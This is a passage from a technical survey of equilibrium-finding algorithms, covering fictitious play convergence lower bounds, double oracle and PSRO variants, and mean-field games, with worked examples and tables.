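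The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly turns a game with convergence rate t^(−1/k) into a larger one with rate t^(−1/(k+1)).

1. **Bundle.** Divide rock-paper-scissors into phases of three runs each. Phase q lasts about 9q rounds and raises the highest total by 1. In the larger game, stage q consists of phases q, q+1, and so on up to 2q − 1. It takes about 13.5q² rounds and raises the highest total by q.
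2. **Stop.** If nothing intervened, phase 2q would come next, with longer runs. A new action prevents this. Its payoffs copy those of the action that leads at the start of each phase, plus a term that keeps count of the phases left in the bundle. Its total stays behind until the bundle ends, and then it takes the lead for exactly one round.
3. **Rewind.** That round puts the first of six "reset" actions in the lead. The players go through three that lower the totals of all the old actions, then three that raise them again. At the end, the differences between rock, paper and scissors are what they should be at the start of phase q + 1, but all three totals are higher than before.
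4. **Repeat.** Stage q + 1 begins. After Q stages the highest total is about Q²/2, while the number of rounds has grown like Q³. NashConv is therefore proportional to 1/Q, or t^(−1/3).

The rewinding is the hard part because one fixed set of payoffs has to meet two requirements at every stage. The reset actions must repair the old totals, and their own totals must stay out of the lead during the bundle. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs that control the repair also determine how the old actions change the reset actions' totals. Abernethy and colleagues make the length of each reset run a polynomial in q, which reduces the infinitely many requirements to a finite list of equations.

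The larger game has the same structure as the smaller one, so the step can be repeated. Going from k to k + 1 adds 2k + 3 actions, whereas Wang's idea of coupling several copies would multiply the number of actions at every step.

The table shows how many rounds a NashConv of 0.01 would take if the constant in front of the rate were 1.

| k | Actions per player | Rate | Rounds to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
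| 2 | 4 | t^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 11 | t^(−1/3) | 10⁶ |
| 4 | 20 | t^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |
| 8 | 76 | t^(−1/8) | 10¹⁶ |

These figures illustrate the exponents, but the constants in the actual games are very different. In the 11-action game, the opening move has payoffs of up to 3 million, while no later payoff exceeds 7.5. As a fraction of the largest payoff, NashConv falls like 2/t at first and drops below 0.01 after about 200 rounds. The t^(−1/3) law takes over only after about 10¹⁶ rounds. For the 20-action game, the constant is about 10⁻⁵⁶ and the first stage alone takes about 10⁶⁷ rounds. Abernethy and colleagues do not claim that such extreme payoffs are necessary, and they also found a seven-action game with rate t^(−1/3). So far, the theorem is evidence about how fast FP converges in the limit, not about how many rounds it needs to reach ordinary accuracy.

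The theorem still rules out any universal exponent, since for every γ > 0 some finite game converges more slowly than t^(−γ). Abernethy and colleagues developed the construction with ChatGPT and Gemini models and verified it in the proof checker Lean. They leave open how slowly a game with n actions can converge when ties play no role. The exponent in their construction shrinks like 1/√n, while Robinson's bound allows exponents as small as 1/(2n − 2). It is also unknown which games obey Karlin's rate. Researchers have proved it for diagonal payoff matrices and generalised rock-paper-scissors under certain tie-breaking rules, and simulations suggest that random games also obey it.

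Softening the responses cures the problem in zero-sum games, as the logarithmic bound of Dziwoki and Horčík shows.

### Averages that keep moving

Robinson's theorem guarantees that the averages approach the set of equilibria, so if a game has only one equilibrium, they converge to it. Some zero-sum games have many equilibria, and *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, April 2026) proves that the averages may then never converge to any one of them.

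In one of Moon's examples, player 1 has two actions and player 2 has three. With the first action, player 2 loses one point if player 1 chose action 1. With the second, player 2 loses one point if player 1 chose action 2. With the third, player 2 always loses 1/4 of a point. In equilibrium player 2 always takes the third action, and player 1 may choose action 1 with any probability between 1/4 and 3/4.

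While player 1's average is inside that range, player 2 keeps taking the third action. That action pays player 1 the same for either choice, so player 1 repeats whichever action has the higher average payoff so far. When the share of action 1 rises above 3/4, player 2 switches to the second action, which rewards player 1's action 2 until action 2 has the higher average payoff. The share of action 1 then falls back to 1/4. If it is 1/4 after t rounds, player 1 needs another 2t rounds of action 1 to bring it back to 3/4. Each swing therefore takes twice as long as all the rounds before it, but NashConv still goes to 0.

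Moon's theorem says that player 1's average cannot converge to any single point, however the players break ties, under four conditions:

- Neither player has a strictly dominated action, which is one that some other strategy always beats.
- Player 1's equilibrium strategies fill a region of positive size, such as an interval for two actions or an area for three.
- Each of those strategies gives every action some probability.
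- Player 1's starting average lies outside the region, as it does when play begins with no history.

The paper's title is therefore broader than its result. When payoffs come from a continuous distribution, a zero-sum game almost always has a unique equilibrium, and the theorem does not apply. In three-action games whose equilibria form only a line segment, Moon's simulations sometimes appeared to settle and sometimes kept drifting, and their long-run behavior is unknown. But in games that do meet the theorem's conditions, a player's average strategy never stops moving.

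### Millions of rounds to climb a staircase

FP also converges in potential games, but it can be slow. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) constructs a two-player potential game in which the number of rounds FP needs even to get close to an equilibrium grows faster than exponentially with the number of actions.

A small game shows the mechanism. Both players receive the same payoff, shown here for four actions each:

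| | Player 2 plays 1 | Player 2 plays 2 | Player 2 plays 3 | Player 2 plays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays 1** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player 1 plays 2** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **Player 1 plays 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **Player 1 plays 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The positive payoffs form a staircase, and at every step exactly one player can gain by moving to the next step. Suppose both players start with action 1, follow FP, and keep their current action in a tie. They stay on the first six steps for 1, 2, 7, 28, 141 and 846 rounds, and reach the payoff of 7 in round 1,026.

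Take the last of those waits. Both players are earning 6, and player 1 could earn 7 by switching to action 4. But player 1's action 3 has built up a total of 845 in earlier rounds, while action 4 has earned nothing. Action 4 gains one point per round on action 3, so player 1 needs 846 rounds to switch. Longer staircases quickly become hopeless:

| Actions per player | Rounds of FP before the top step | Moves with iterated best response |
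|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38 | 4 |
| 4 | 1,025 | 6 |
| 5 | 54,332 | 8 |
| 6 | 4,745,359 | 10 |

Iterated best response (IBR) ignores the history and climbs one step per move. Averaging made exact best responses work in two-player Blotto, but here averaging, not the exact best responses, causes the delay.

### Softened responses are slow there too

One might hope that softer responses would let players try the next step earlier. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, proved in January 2026 that for a large family of softened responses they do not help enough. In this family, called follow the regularised leader, a player's strategy in each round maximises

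$$\sum_a x(a)\,U_a(t) - \frac{1}{\eta_t}R(x)$$

Here x is the strategy, U_a(t) is action a's total, R is a regulariser that penalises concentrating on few actions, and η_t is the learning rate. If R is negative entropy, the strategy is a softmax of the totals.

The lower bound is for two players with m actions each who share the same payoffs. They can need at least 2^(c·m·log m) rounds, for some constant c, before their current strategies are within 1/poly(m) of a Nash equilibrium, an error that shrinks as a power of m. The bound holds for any regulariser that treats all actions alike, including entropy, squared distance and the logarithmic penalty, and for any learning rate t^(−α) with 0 ≤ α < 1. It holds whether the players move simultaneously or take turns.

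A softmax of total payoffs with learning rate η is equivalent to the softmax of *average* payoffs used in stochastic fictitious play (SFP), with temperature τ = 1/(ηt). With η = t^(−α), the temperature is t^(α−1), so at α = 1/2 it is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. The theorem covers softmax responses whose temperature falls towards 0 at these rates. It excludes α = 1, which corresponds to SFP at a fixed temperature. Fixed-temperature SFP might be faster, but its target would be a quantal response equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium.

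Softening fails because it makes each switch happen only slightly earlier. A softened player starts trying the next action once that action's total is within about 1/η, or t^α, of the leader's, but the deficit the action has to make up grows in proportion to t. On the staircase, a softmax player with η = 1 would shorten the 846-round wait by only a few rounds.

Low regret does not help either. Most of these methods have low regret, so joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) quickly while the players are still far down the staircase. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that low-regret players who take turns and change strategy only when they gain at least ε come within 2ε of a Nash equilibrium after a number of rounds at most exponential in 1/ε². This bound is still very large when ε is small. Gradient descent, by contrast, reaches an error of 1/poly(m) efficiently in potential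 games.

Exact FP can be even slower with many players. Anagnostides and colleagues build potential games with n players and two actions each in which FP takes at least 2^(c·2ⁿ) rounds, which is doubly exponential in n. The players must follow a path through the 2ⁿ combinations of actions without skipping a step. Such a path can pass through a fixed fraction of all the combinations, and the wait at the k-th step is at least (k−1)! rounds. The result holds for players who respond to the others' joint history and for an error of about 1/2ⁿ of the largest payoff.

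Softened responses are still slow in two-player potential games if the temperature falls at the rates the theorem covers. Whether they are as slow with more players is an open question, because it is harder to keep players on a single path when they all give some probability to actions off it.

### Choosing the averaging weight

Another fix keeps the exact best responses but changes the weight of the newest one, which is 1/(t+1) in FP. Almost Greedy Fictitious Play, a method for two-player zero-sum games from *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026), chooses the weight that minimizes NashConv after the update.

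If both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors, the best response is paper. The best weight for it is 2/3, so each player's average becomes 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper. Paper and scissors now tie as best responses. If both players then pick scissors, its best weight is 1/2. They next add rock with weight 1/3 and paper with weight 1/4. NashConv after these four updates is 2/3, 1/3, 2/9 and 1/6. If this pattern continues, NashConv reaches 0.01 after 67 updates, while ordinary fictitious play takes about 17,800 rounds.

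If the players had picked paper at the first tie, however, any positive weight would have increased NashConv, so the best weight would have been 0 and the method would have stopped there permanently. Markakis and Santorinaios therefore require a weight of at least δ, a tiny positive number. An update of size δ may increase NashConv slightly, but it breaks the tie.

NashConv provably falls at a rate of 1/(κT) after T updates, until it levels off at about √(δ/κ). The number κ depends on the game and measures how large the payoff gap between the best response and the next-best action is relative to the current NashConv. When κ is small, the best response soon stops being best as its weight grows, so the method can take only short steps.

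Markakis and Santorinaios could not bound κ. They also define it as the largest value of the ratio over all pairs of strategies, but their proof uses it as a lower bound and so needs the smallest. That smallest value is generally 0, because some pairs are arbitrarily close to a tie without being near equilibrium. The proof therefore supports the 1/T rate only for runs on which the ratio stays above some positive number.

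The experiments are more encouraging. In random games with 50 and 500 actions per player, NashConv fell roughly in proportion to the number of actions divided by T. In rock-paper-scissors with δ = 10⁻⁴, it levelled off just under 0.01, as predicted. Each update takes longer than a round of FP because it includes a search for the best weight. Even so, in a random game with 50 actions, the method reached a NashConv of 10⁻⁴ in about 4 seconds, while FP took about 195.

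Markakis and Santorinaios did not report tests on Wang's game, where FP is known to be slower than in random games. Their method also needs someone who can see both players' averages and payoffs to choose the weight, so it can solve a known game, but independent players could not follow it. Markakis and Santorinaios suggest potential games as a promising next step, because once the best responses form a pure equilibrium, a weight of 1 moves the players directly to it.

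## Double oracle and PSRO: adding one best response at a time

Fictitious play (FP) gives every past response the same weight, however bad it has turned out to be. Double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, keeps the past responses but recomputes their weights after each addition. On the four-action staircase, FP takes 1,025 rounds to reach the top step, while double oracle takes six additions.

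### Growing a small game

An "oracle" here is any procedure that finds a best response, and each of the two players has one. The method repeats four steps:

1. Give each player a small set of strategies, often just one.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the small game in which players may use only their own sets.
3. For each player, search the full game for a best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy.
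4. If neither player gains by switching, stop. Otherwise add the responses to the sets and go back to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, with both players starting from rock, this takes three rounds:

| Round | Each player's set | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response in the full game | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 2 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 2 |
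| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | None gains | 0 |

When the process stops, the result is an equilibrium, because step 4 checks exactly what the definition requires. The process must stop because every round before the last adds at least one new strategy, and there can be no more additions than there are strategies outside the starting sets (*CAP-DO*, 2026). For two-player Blotto with 3,003 allocations per player, the limit is 6,004 additions.

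But NashConv need not fall along the way. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) points out that rock-paper-scissors is a bad case for double oracle, because its only equilibrium uses every action and the method has to add them all. Double oracle saves work when some equilibrium uses few strategies. Bakhtin and colleagues relied on this in Diplomacy, where their agent DORA grows its list of candidate orders in the same way.

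### Training the responses

When a game has too many strategies to search, Lanctot and colleagues use reinforcement learning to find a response, in a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Each player has a population of trained networks. A program plays the networks against each other and records their average payoffs in a table, which serves as the small game. It then computes a mixture over each population and trains a new network for each player against opponents drawn from the other players' mixtures. The opponents don't change during training, so each new network faces an ordinary single-player learning problem.

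Several methods from earlier sections are special cases of PSRO. If the mixture puts all its weight on the newest network, PSRO is iterated best response. Equal weights give FP, and weights from a Nash equilibrium of the table give double oracle.

Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much agents come to depend on a particular partner when they train only against each other's current play. They trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in small mazes, in several runs that differed only in the random seed, and then paired player 1 from one run with player 2 from another. On three maps, these mismatched pairs scored 34%, 63% and 72% less than pairs that had trained together. The losses fell to 5.5%, 8% and 15% with a parallel version of PSRO, in which each of ten levels trains against a mixture of the levels up to its own.

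In Leduc poker, a game with a six-card deck, PSRO initially lowered NashConv faster than a neural-network version of FP, but it then levelled off and FP ended closer to equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that PSRO is less precise because it picks one whole policy at the start of each game, while the FP network learns how to randomise at each decision.

### A game that takes a million exact responses

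In practice double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) prove in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that it can need exponentially many.

Their clearest example is a game in which both players name a number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the bigger number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if the number is bigger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to name the highest number. Suppose both players start with the set {0}. The best response to 0 is 1, which wins 2 points, while any higher number wins only 1. When the game is restricted to 0 and 1, both players name 1, and the best response to that is 2.

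The highest number in the players' sets rises by at most one per round. If that number is M, then M + 1 beats everything in the sets, and beats M by 2 points, so no number above M + 1 can be the best response to any mixture over them. Until the sets include the highest number in the game, each player could gain 2 points by switching, and NashConv stays at 4.

The number of rounds is exponential in the size of the game's description, which is short because players write their numbers in binary, one digit per move, without seeing each other's digits. A referee only has to track whether the numbers so far are equal, might end up one apart, or must end up further apart. With 20 digits there are about a million numbers, so double oracle needs about a million rounds if it starts at 0, and on average a number of the same order if it starts at random.

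A less exact response would do much better. A player who drew at random from all the numbers that beat the current one would need about 14 draws on average to climb from 0 to the top. Improving moves also get further than best ones in large random games.

Zhang and Sandholm give four constructions of this kind, and the simpler the structure of the game, the more the result depends on how double oracle breaks ties:

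| Kind of game | Starting strategies | Small-game equilibria | Best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, players do not see the position | Random | Unique | Unique |
| Zero-sum, players see the position | Random | Unique | Slowest choice |
| Not zero-sum, tree-shaped | Slowest choice | Slowest choice | Any choice |
| Zero-sum, tree-shaped, players see the position | Slowest choice | Slowest choice | Slowest choice |

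"Slowest choice" means that an adversary picks whichever option delays the process most. In a tree-shaped game, only one sequence of moves leads to each position. In the second row, for example, the winner always gets 1 point, so every bigger number is an equally good response, and double oracle is slow only if it keeps picking the next number up. The result in the last row also no longer holds if players add a response only when it gains at least some small amount, but this rule doesn't help in the first three rows. For tree-shaped zero-sum games, some variants of double oracle provably finish in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game.

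### Judging a response by what it adds

Double oracle uses only the small game to choose which opponent mixture to respond to. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) proves that for any such rule and any N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies in which PSRO with exact responses either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In some of these games, a rule with access to all the payoffs would reach an equilibrium after adding only a few strategies.

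Global PSRO tests strategies before adding them to the population. In each round, it draws several mixtures over the current population and trains a response to each. For each response, it estimates how exploitable the population's best mixture would be if that response were added. It then adds the response with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent it trained to make that estimate.

Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same number of training steps, including the steps that Global PSRO uses to train candidates it discards. In the bidding game Goofspiel with 13 cards, Global PSRO's population had an estimated exploitability of 0.046 after 154 million steps, compared with 0.193 for PSRO with Nash mixtures and 0.132 for the best of the other methods. Picking a candidate at random removed much of this advantage, so it comes largely from how Global PSRO selects candidates. In Kuhn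 poker, which has only two actions per player, PSRO with Nash mixtures did slightly better than Global PSRO.

Global PSRO would still be slow in the bigger-number game, because even the best choice among exact best responses would raise the largest known number only slightly. All its candidates are best responses to mixtures of known numbers, so none can exceed M + 1, and the extra opponent it adds cannot exceed M + 2.

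Other work changes how the small game is solved instead of changing the responses. In *Online Double Oracle* and its successors, the players don't solve each small game exactly but learn in it, using softmax weights based on past payoffs. The original version resets all the weights to equal whenever a new strategy is added. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) gives the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start. If two old strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one would have had weight 3, the player uses them 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 of the time.

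Computing this weight requires only the new strategy's payoff against the opponent's average past play. With k strategies and T rounds, the guaranteed error falls from order √(k ln k / T) to √(k/T), provided that new strategies don't make up too much of the play when they are added. That guarantee covers only deviations to strategies already in the sets. In experiments on matrix games and small card games, Wang and colleagues often got the best results by giving past payoffs less influence than the theoretically prescribed amount.

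### Three or more players

The argument that double oracle stops only at an equilibrium doesn't depend on the number of players. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) proves that a version for several players finds an equilibrium of any finite game in finitely many steps. But this algorithm has to solve every small game exactly. A linear program does this quickly for two-player zero-sum games, but no efficient method is known for other games. The payoff table alone covers ten million combinations when there are seven players with ten networks each.

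A second difficulty is that equilibria may not be interchangeable outside two-player zero-sum games. In those games, each player can take their part from a different equilibrium and the result is still an equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) gives a traffic example where this fails. Suppose two drivers meet at a junction, and each scores 1 for getting through, 0 for waiting and −10 for a crash. "I go, you wait" and "you go, I wait" are both equilibria, but if each driver follows the one that favours them, they crash. A best response to one equilibrium may therefore be useless against players who have settled on another.

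#### A response that counts wins

Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, replaced the Nash equilibrium with α-Rank as the target, because α-Rank is unique and easier to compute. It uses a random walk over combinations of strategies. The walk moves when one player can improve by switching strategies, and very rarely moves when a switch makes that player worse off. Each combination's weight is the share of time the walk spends there.

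They found that exact best responses can miss this target. In one of their examples, two players choose from the same five strategies, with these payoffs to the row player (they use symbols for the sizes, and the numbers here are one choice that works):

| | A | B | C | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
| **B** | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.1 |
| **C** | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
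| **D** | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| **X** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

In the full game, X beats every other strategy by a tiny margin, so α-Rank puts all its weight on X. Suppose the population starts with C. The best response to C is D, which wins 10 against it, so α-Rank moves all its weight to D. The best response to D is A, which then gets all the weight, and the best response to A is B. With all four in the population, α-Rank spreads its weight over them, mostly on A and B. Against this mix, C earns more than 30 on average because of its huge win against B, while X earns 0.1. The best response is therefore C, which is already in the population, so the process stops without finding X.

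Muller and colleagues fix this with a "preference-based" response, which maximises the chance of beating the opponent's strategy and ignores the margin. X beats all four strategies, so its chance is 1, while no other strategy has a chance above one half. This method therefore picks X immediately.

The failure comes from combining exact best responses with α-Rank. Double oracle with Nash equilibria would have found X, because X earns 0.1 against any mixture of A, B, C and D, while the small game with only those four is symmetric and has value 0. With more players, Nash equilibria lose this advantage because they are so hard to compute.

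In random games with four and five players and up to 30 strategies per player, a million games for each size, the preference-based response consistently found more of the target than the exact one. But it can fail too, as in a constructed three-player game where a player must add a strategy that looks weak until another player also changes, so the process stops before reaching the target. Requiring each response to be new, whenever some new strategy improves on a combination in the target, removes this failure.

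#### Letting the players coordinate

Marris and colleagues keep the payoff-maximising response but change how the small game is solved. Their method, joint PSRO, uses a correlated equilibrium, in which a coordinator draws a combination of strategies and privately tells each player their part, and no player gains by disobeying. For the two drivers, a coin toss that decides who goes is a correlated equilibrium, and each driver averages 0.5. In the Nash equilibrium that treats them alike, each driver goes 1/11 of the time, so both wait in 83% of meetings and each averages 0.

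Finding a correlated equilibrium takes only a linear program, even with many players. Many may exist, so Marris and colleagues usually select the one that spreads probability most evenly over combinations of strategies. Each player then responds to the others' *joint* distribution, and can exploit or fit in with their coordination. They prove that with exact responses the process ends at a correlated equilibrium of the full game. A simpler version, which they used in their main experiments, ends at a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

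In three-player Kuhn poker, several versions converged to a CCE within numerical accuracy. In a trading game where two players succeed only if they agree on a deal, the versions with exact CCEs all found the best outcome, while standard PSRO mixtures did not. These games were small enough to compute exact best responses, and the players need a coordinator during play as well as during training. A CCE guarantees as little here as it did in Shapley's game.

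### When a weak response ends the search

With trained responses, the stopping rule no longer guarantees an equilibrium. Suppose a new network gains g over the current solution, and the true best response would gain s more. The player's incentive to switch is g + s, but the experimenter measures only g.

If s is never more than ε, then stopping when g reaches 0 leaves an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) proves this for two-player zero-sum games. For a network trained by reinforcement learning, however, ε is usually unknown. For example, in the second round of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose paper. A learner that fails to discover scissors finds no gain, so the process stops with a measured gain of 0 and a true NashConv of 2.

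In *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), the attacker's response is exact, but the other side's comes from reinforcement learning with no bound on its error, so the paper calls its result an "empirical equilibrium". The process stops when a new policy no longer improves the value of the small game by more than a set threshold. This rule can stop the process too early even with exact responses. In rock-paper-scissors, the value of the small game is 0 in all three rounds, so the process would stop while both players are still choosing paper.

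In *CAP-DO*, a trained model proposes the starting sets, and exact best responses over all strategies determine when to stop. A bad proposal can therefore slow the algorithm but cannot produce a false equilibrium. This only works in games where exact best responses can be computed.

### Making trained responses cheaper

One reason for weak responses is the number of games needed to train them. PSRO normally trains each player's response in separate games, so this number grows with the number of players. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) instead record one set of games in which all players use their current mixtures, and train every response on it.

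The simplest version worked in Kuhn poker but stalled in Leduc poker, which is larger. The games it recorded were played only with the current mixtures, so they contained little information about the unusual moves that a best response may need. Bighashdel and colleagues got the best results when, while recording, players used their half-trained new response instead of the current mixture with probability δ = 0.5. In Leduc poker, this came close to ordinary PSRO's NashConv with 1 million training games instead of 2 million. Training separately in every tenth round closed the remaining gap and took another 100,000 games. They computed NashConv exactly, so weaknesses in the responses that the measurement missed can't explain this result.

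The theory supports it less well. If the responses are within ε of the best against the altered mixtures, the process ends at an (ε + 2Rδ)-equilibrium, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. At δ = 0.5 the second term equals R, the most that any player could ever gain, so every strategy profile satisfies the bound. The saving should be larger with more players, but the proof and the experiments cover only games between two sides.

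PSRO has to solve a whole learning problem for every policy it adds, which may not be worth the computation. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed exact exploitability in five two-player zero-sum games with millions of decision situations, such as versions of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. Over 7,000 training runs, PSRO and other methods based on FP or double oracle did no better than policy gradient methods, which adjust one policy a little at a time. The policy gradient methods that worked maximise payoff with a bonus for randomness and a limit on the size of each change, much like a softmax response taken in small steps.

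Bighashdel and colleagues found the opposite in three simulated games of chasing and pushing, where PSRO beat agents that learned simultaneously. But the simultaneous learners used a method that produces deterministic policies, which opponents can exploit easily, and the researchers could only estimate exploitability by training opponents. Rudolph and colleagues tested many settings and measured exploitability exactly, so their evidence is stronger for two-player zero-sum games. Zhang and colleagues compared Global PSRO only with other PSRO variants, which leaves open whether it would beat a well-tuned policy gradient method.

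## Mean-field games: best responses with infinitely many players

Adding players usually makes best responses harder to compute, but the problem becomes simpler when there are so many identical players that no single one noticeably affects the others. Each player then needs to know only how the crowd is distributed, such as the share of drivers on each road. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions developed the theory of these "mean-field games" in the mid-2000s, and Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines did so independently. Best responses can still cycle with infinitely many players, for much the same reasons as with two or three.

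### A crowd that best-responds to itself

In a mean-field game with several steps, each player has a state, such as a position in a building, and a policy for choosing actions in each state. The crowd is the distribution of players over states and actions at every step. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) defines an equilibrium as a policy and a crowd such that the policy is a best response to the crowd, and the crowd is the one that results when everybody uses the policy.

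The standard way to look for an equilibrium alternates between the two conditions:

1. Hold the crowd fixed and find a best response to it, working backwards from the last step. This is an ordinary single-player problem.
2. Let everybody use that response, and compute the new crowd by working forwards from the first step.

In iterated best response (IBR), all players switch at once to a best response to the current crowd. If the crowd stops changing, it is an equilibrium. The measure of progress is exploitability, which here means how much one player could gain by switching to a best response while the crowd stays the same.

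### Two places, and everyone prefers the emptier one

Suppose each player chooses between places A and B and receives a penalty equal to the share of players who choose the same place. If 80% choose A, the penalty is 0.8 at A and 0.2 at B. The only equilibrium is an even split, where both penalties are 0.5.

Exact best responses never reach the equilibrium. If 80% of the crowd starts in A, everyone's best response is B, so the whole crowd moves there. B then has cost 1 and A has cost 0, so everyone moves to A, and the crowd keeps switching forever. The table shows the share of the crowd in A.

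| Round | Exact response | Softmax, τ = 1 | Softmax, τ = 0.25 | Average under fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 0% | 35% | 8% | 40% |
| 3 | 100% | 57% | 97% | 60% |
| 4 | 0% | 46% | 2% | 45% |
| 5 | 100% | 52% | 98% | 56% |

With a softmax response, if p is the share in A, the next share is

$$B(p) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(2p-1)/\tau}}$$

Its slope at p = 1/2 is −1/(2τ). An excess of one percentage point in A therefore becomes a shortfall of 1/(2τ) points in the next round, which is smaller than the excess only if τ > 0.5. Above that temperature the crowd settles at the even split, and below it the crowd keeps swinging. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of players, because each player's cost is the share of players present, not the number.

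Under fictitious play (FP), the average crowd settles without any softening. After t rounds, it is within 30/t percentage points of 50%. But as in the earlier game with actions A and B, the crowd itself keeps moving back and forth together. From the second round on, everyone's cost is 1, twice the equilibrium cost.

Damping is another remedy, in which only a share α of the players reconsider in each round. Guo and Laurière work out the general condition, which in this example is

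$$\alpha < \frac{2}{1 + 1/(2\tau)}$$

At τ = 0.1 the crowd settles if fewer than a third reconsider at each step, and at τ = 0.01 if fewer than about 4% do. This limit falls roughly in proportion to τ, rather than to τ² as in matching pennies, because here the responses push the crowd directly back towards the equilibrium. With exact responses and a fixed α, the crowd never quite settles. At α = 0.1 it eventually alternates between 52.6% and 47.4%.

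If players prefer the *fuller* place, the even split is still an equilibrium, but damping doesn't stabilise it because any excess in A attracts more players to A. Guo and Laurière show that when τ is below 0.5, no positive α makes the even split stable. The crowd instead gathers in one place, which is also an equilibrium with exact responses.

### Why the exact iteration is generally not a contraction

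Many early convergence proofs assume that the "respond, then recompute" step is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two crowds by at least a fixed factor. Repeating a contraction leads to the same resting point from any starting crowd.

Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the contraction assumption almost never holds for exact best responses when states and actions are finite. A rule that picks the best action, or mixes evenly over tied ones, can produce only finitely many policies. As the crowd changes gradually, the chosen policy can therefore only stay the same or jump. At a jump, two almost identical crowds produce policies that differ by a fixed amount, and if the resulting crowds differ too, the step has moved them further apart. So the step can be a contraction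 only if it leads to the same new crowd from every old one, as when one action is always best.

The theorem removes the usual reason for expecting the iteration to converge, and the two-places game shows what can happen without it. The iteration can still converge. When players prefer the fuller place, exact responses jump at the even split, yet the crowd reaches an equilibrium in one round from any other start.

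### What softening fixes, and what it costs

Cui and Koeppl replace the exact response with a softmax weighted by a fixed "prior" policy, the same formula that the Diplomacy agents used with a policy imitating humans. The response then changes smoothly with the crowd. With m actions and a uniform prior, they prove that the iteration is a contraction if

$$\tau > \frac{m(m-1)}{2}\,K_Q K_\Psi$$

K_Q bounds how fast payoffs change with the crowd, and K_Ψ bounds how fast the crowd changes with the policy. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of actions grows, because the factor in front is 1 for two actions but 2,145 for 66.

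They also prove that as the temperature τ goes to 0, the resting points become approximate equilibria of the game with a large but finite number of players. The temperature therefore has to be high enough for convergence and low enough for accuracy, and a value that satisfies both may not exist.

Their left-right game shows the conflict between convergence and accuracy. It is the two-places game with the penalty for going right doubled, so in equilibrium two thirds of the crowd go left. They guarantee convergence above a temperature of τ = 1, and in their experiments the iteration settled from about 0.7. The slope calculation puts the threshold near 0.73. At that temperature only 58% of the crowd go left, and a player could gain about 0.10 by always going left. Uniform random choice has an exploitability of 0.25, so softmax removes more than half of the error, but lowering the temperature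 to reduce it further would bring back the cycle.

To get closer to the exact equilibrium, Cui and Koeppl use "prior descent", which runs the softmax iteration until it settles, makes the result the new prior, and repeats. In the left-right game at τ = 1, the share going left rises from 50% to 57%, then 61%, then 63%, and approaches 67%. The process can stop only when both directions give the same payoff, because otherwise the softmax would still move the policy away from its prior.

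Their epidemic game is harder. Over 50 steps, players choose between going out and social distancing, and both distancing and being infected are penalized. The best fixed temperature with a uniform prior left an average exploitability of about 0.281, and prior descent reduced it to about 0.068. That reduction required raising the temperature after each repetition, because prior descent at a fixed temperature had not settled after 1,000 repetitions.

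Softening the best response did not help in a taxi game with about 2²⁷ states, where the policy swung between two regions of the map. The uniform prior was so bad, with an exploitability of about 35, that no temperature gave both convergence and good play. Cui and Koeppl thought prior descent might help but found that testing it with neural networks took too much computation.

### Monotonicity

The main alternatives to softmax iteration rely on a condition due to Lasry and Lions. Suppose the reward in state x is a part that doesn't depend on the crowd plus a part r(x, μ) that does. The game is monotone if, for any two crowds μ and μ′,

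$$\sum_x \big(\mu(x)-\mu'(x)\big)\big(r(x,\mu)-r(x,\mu')\big) \le 0$$

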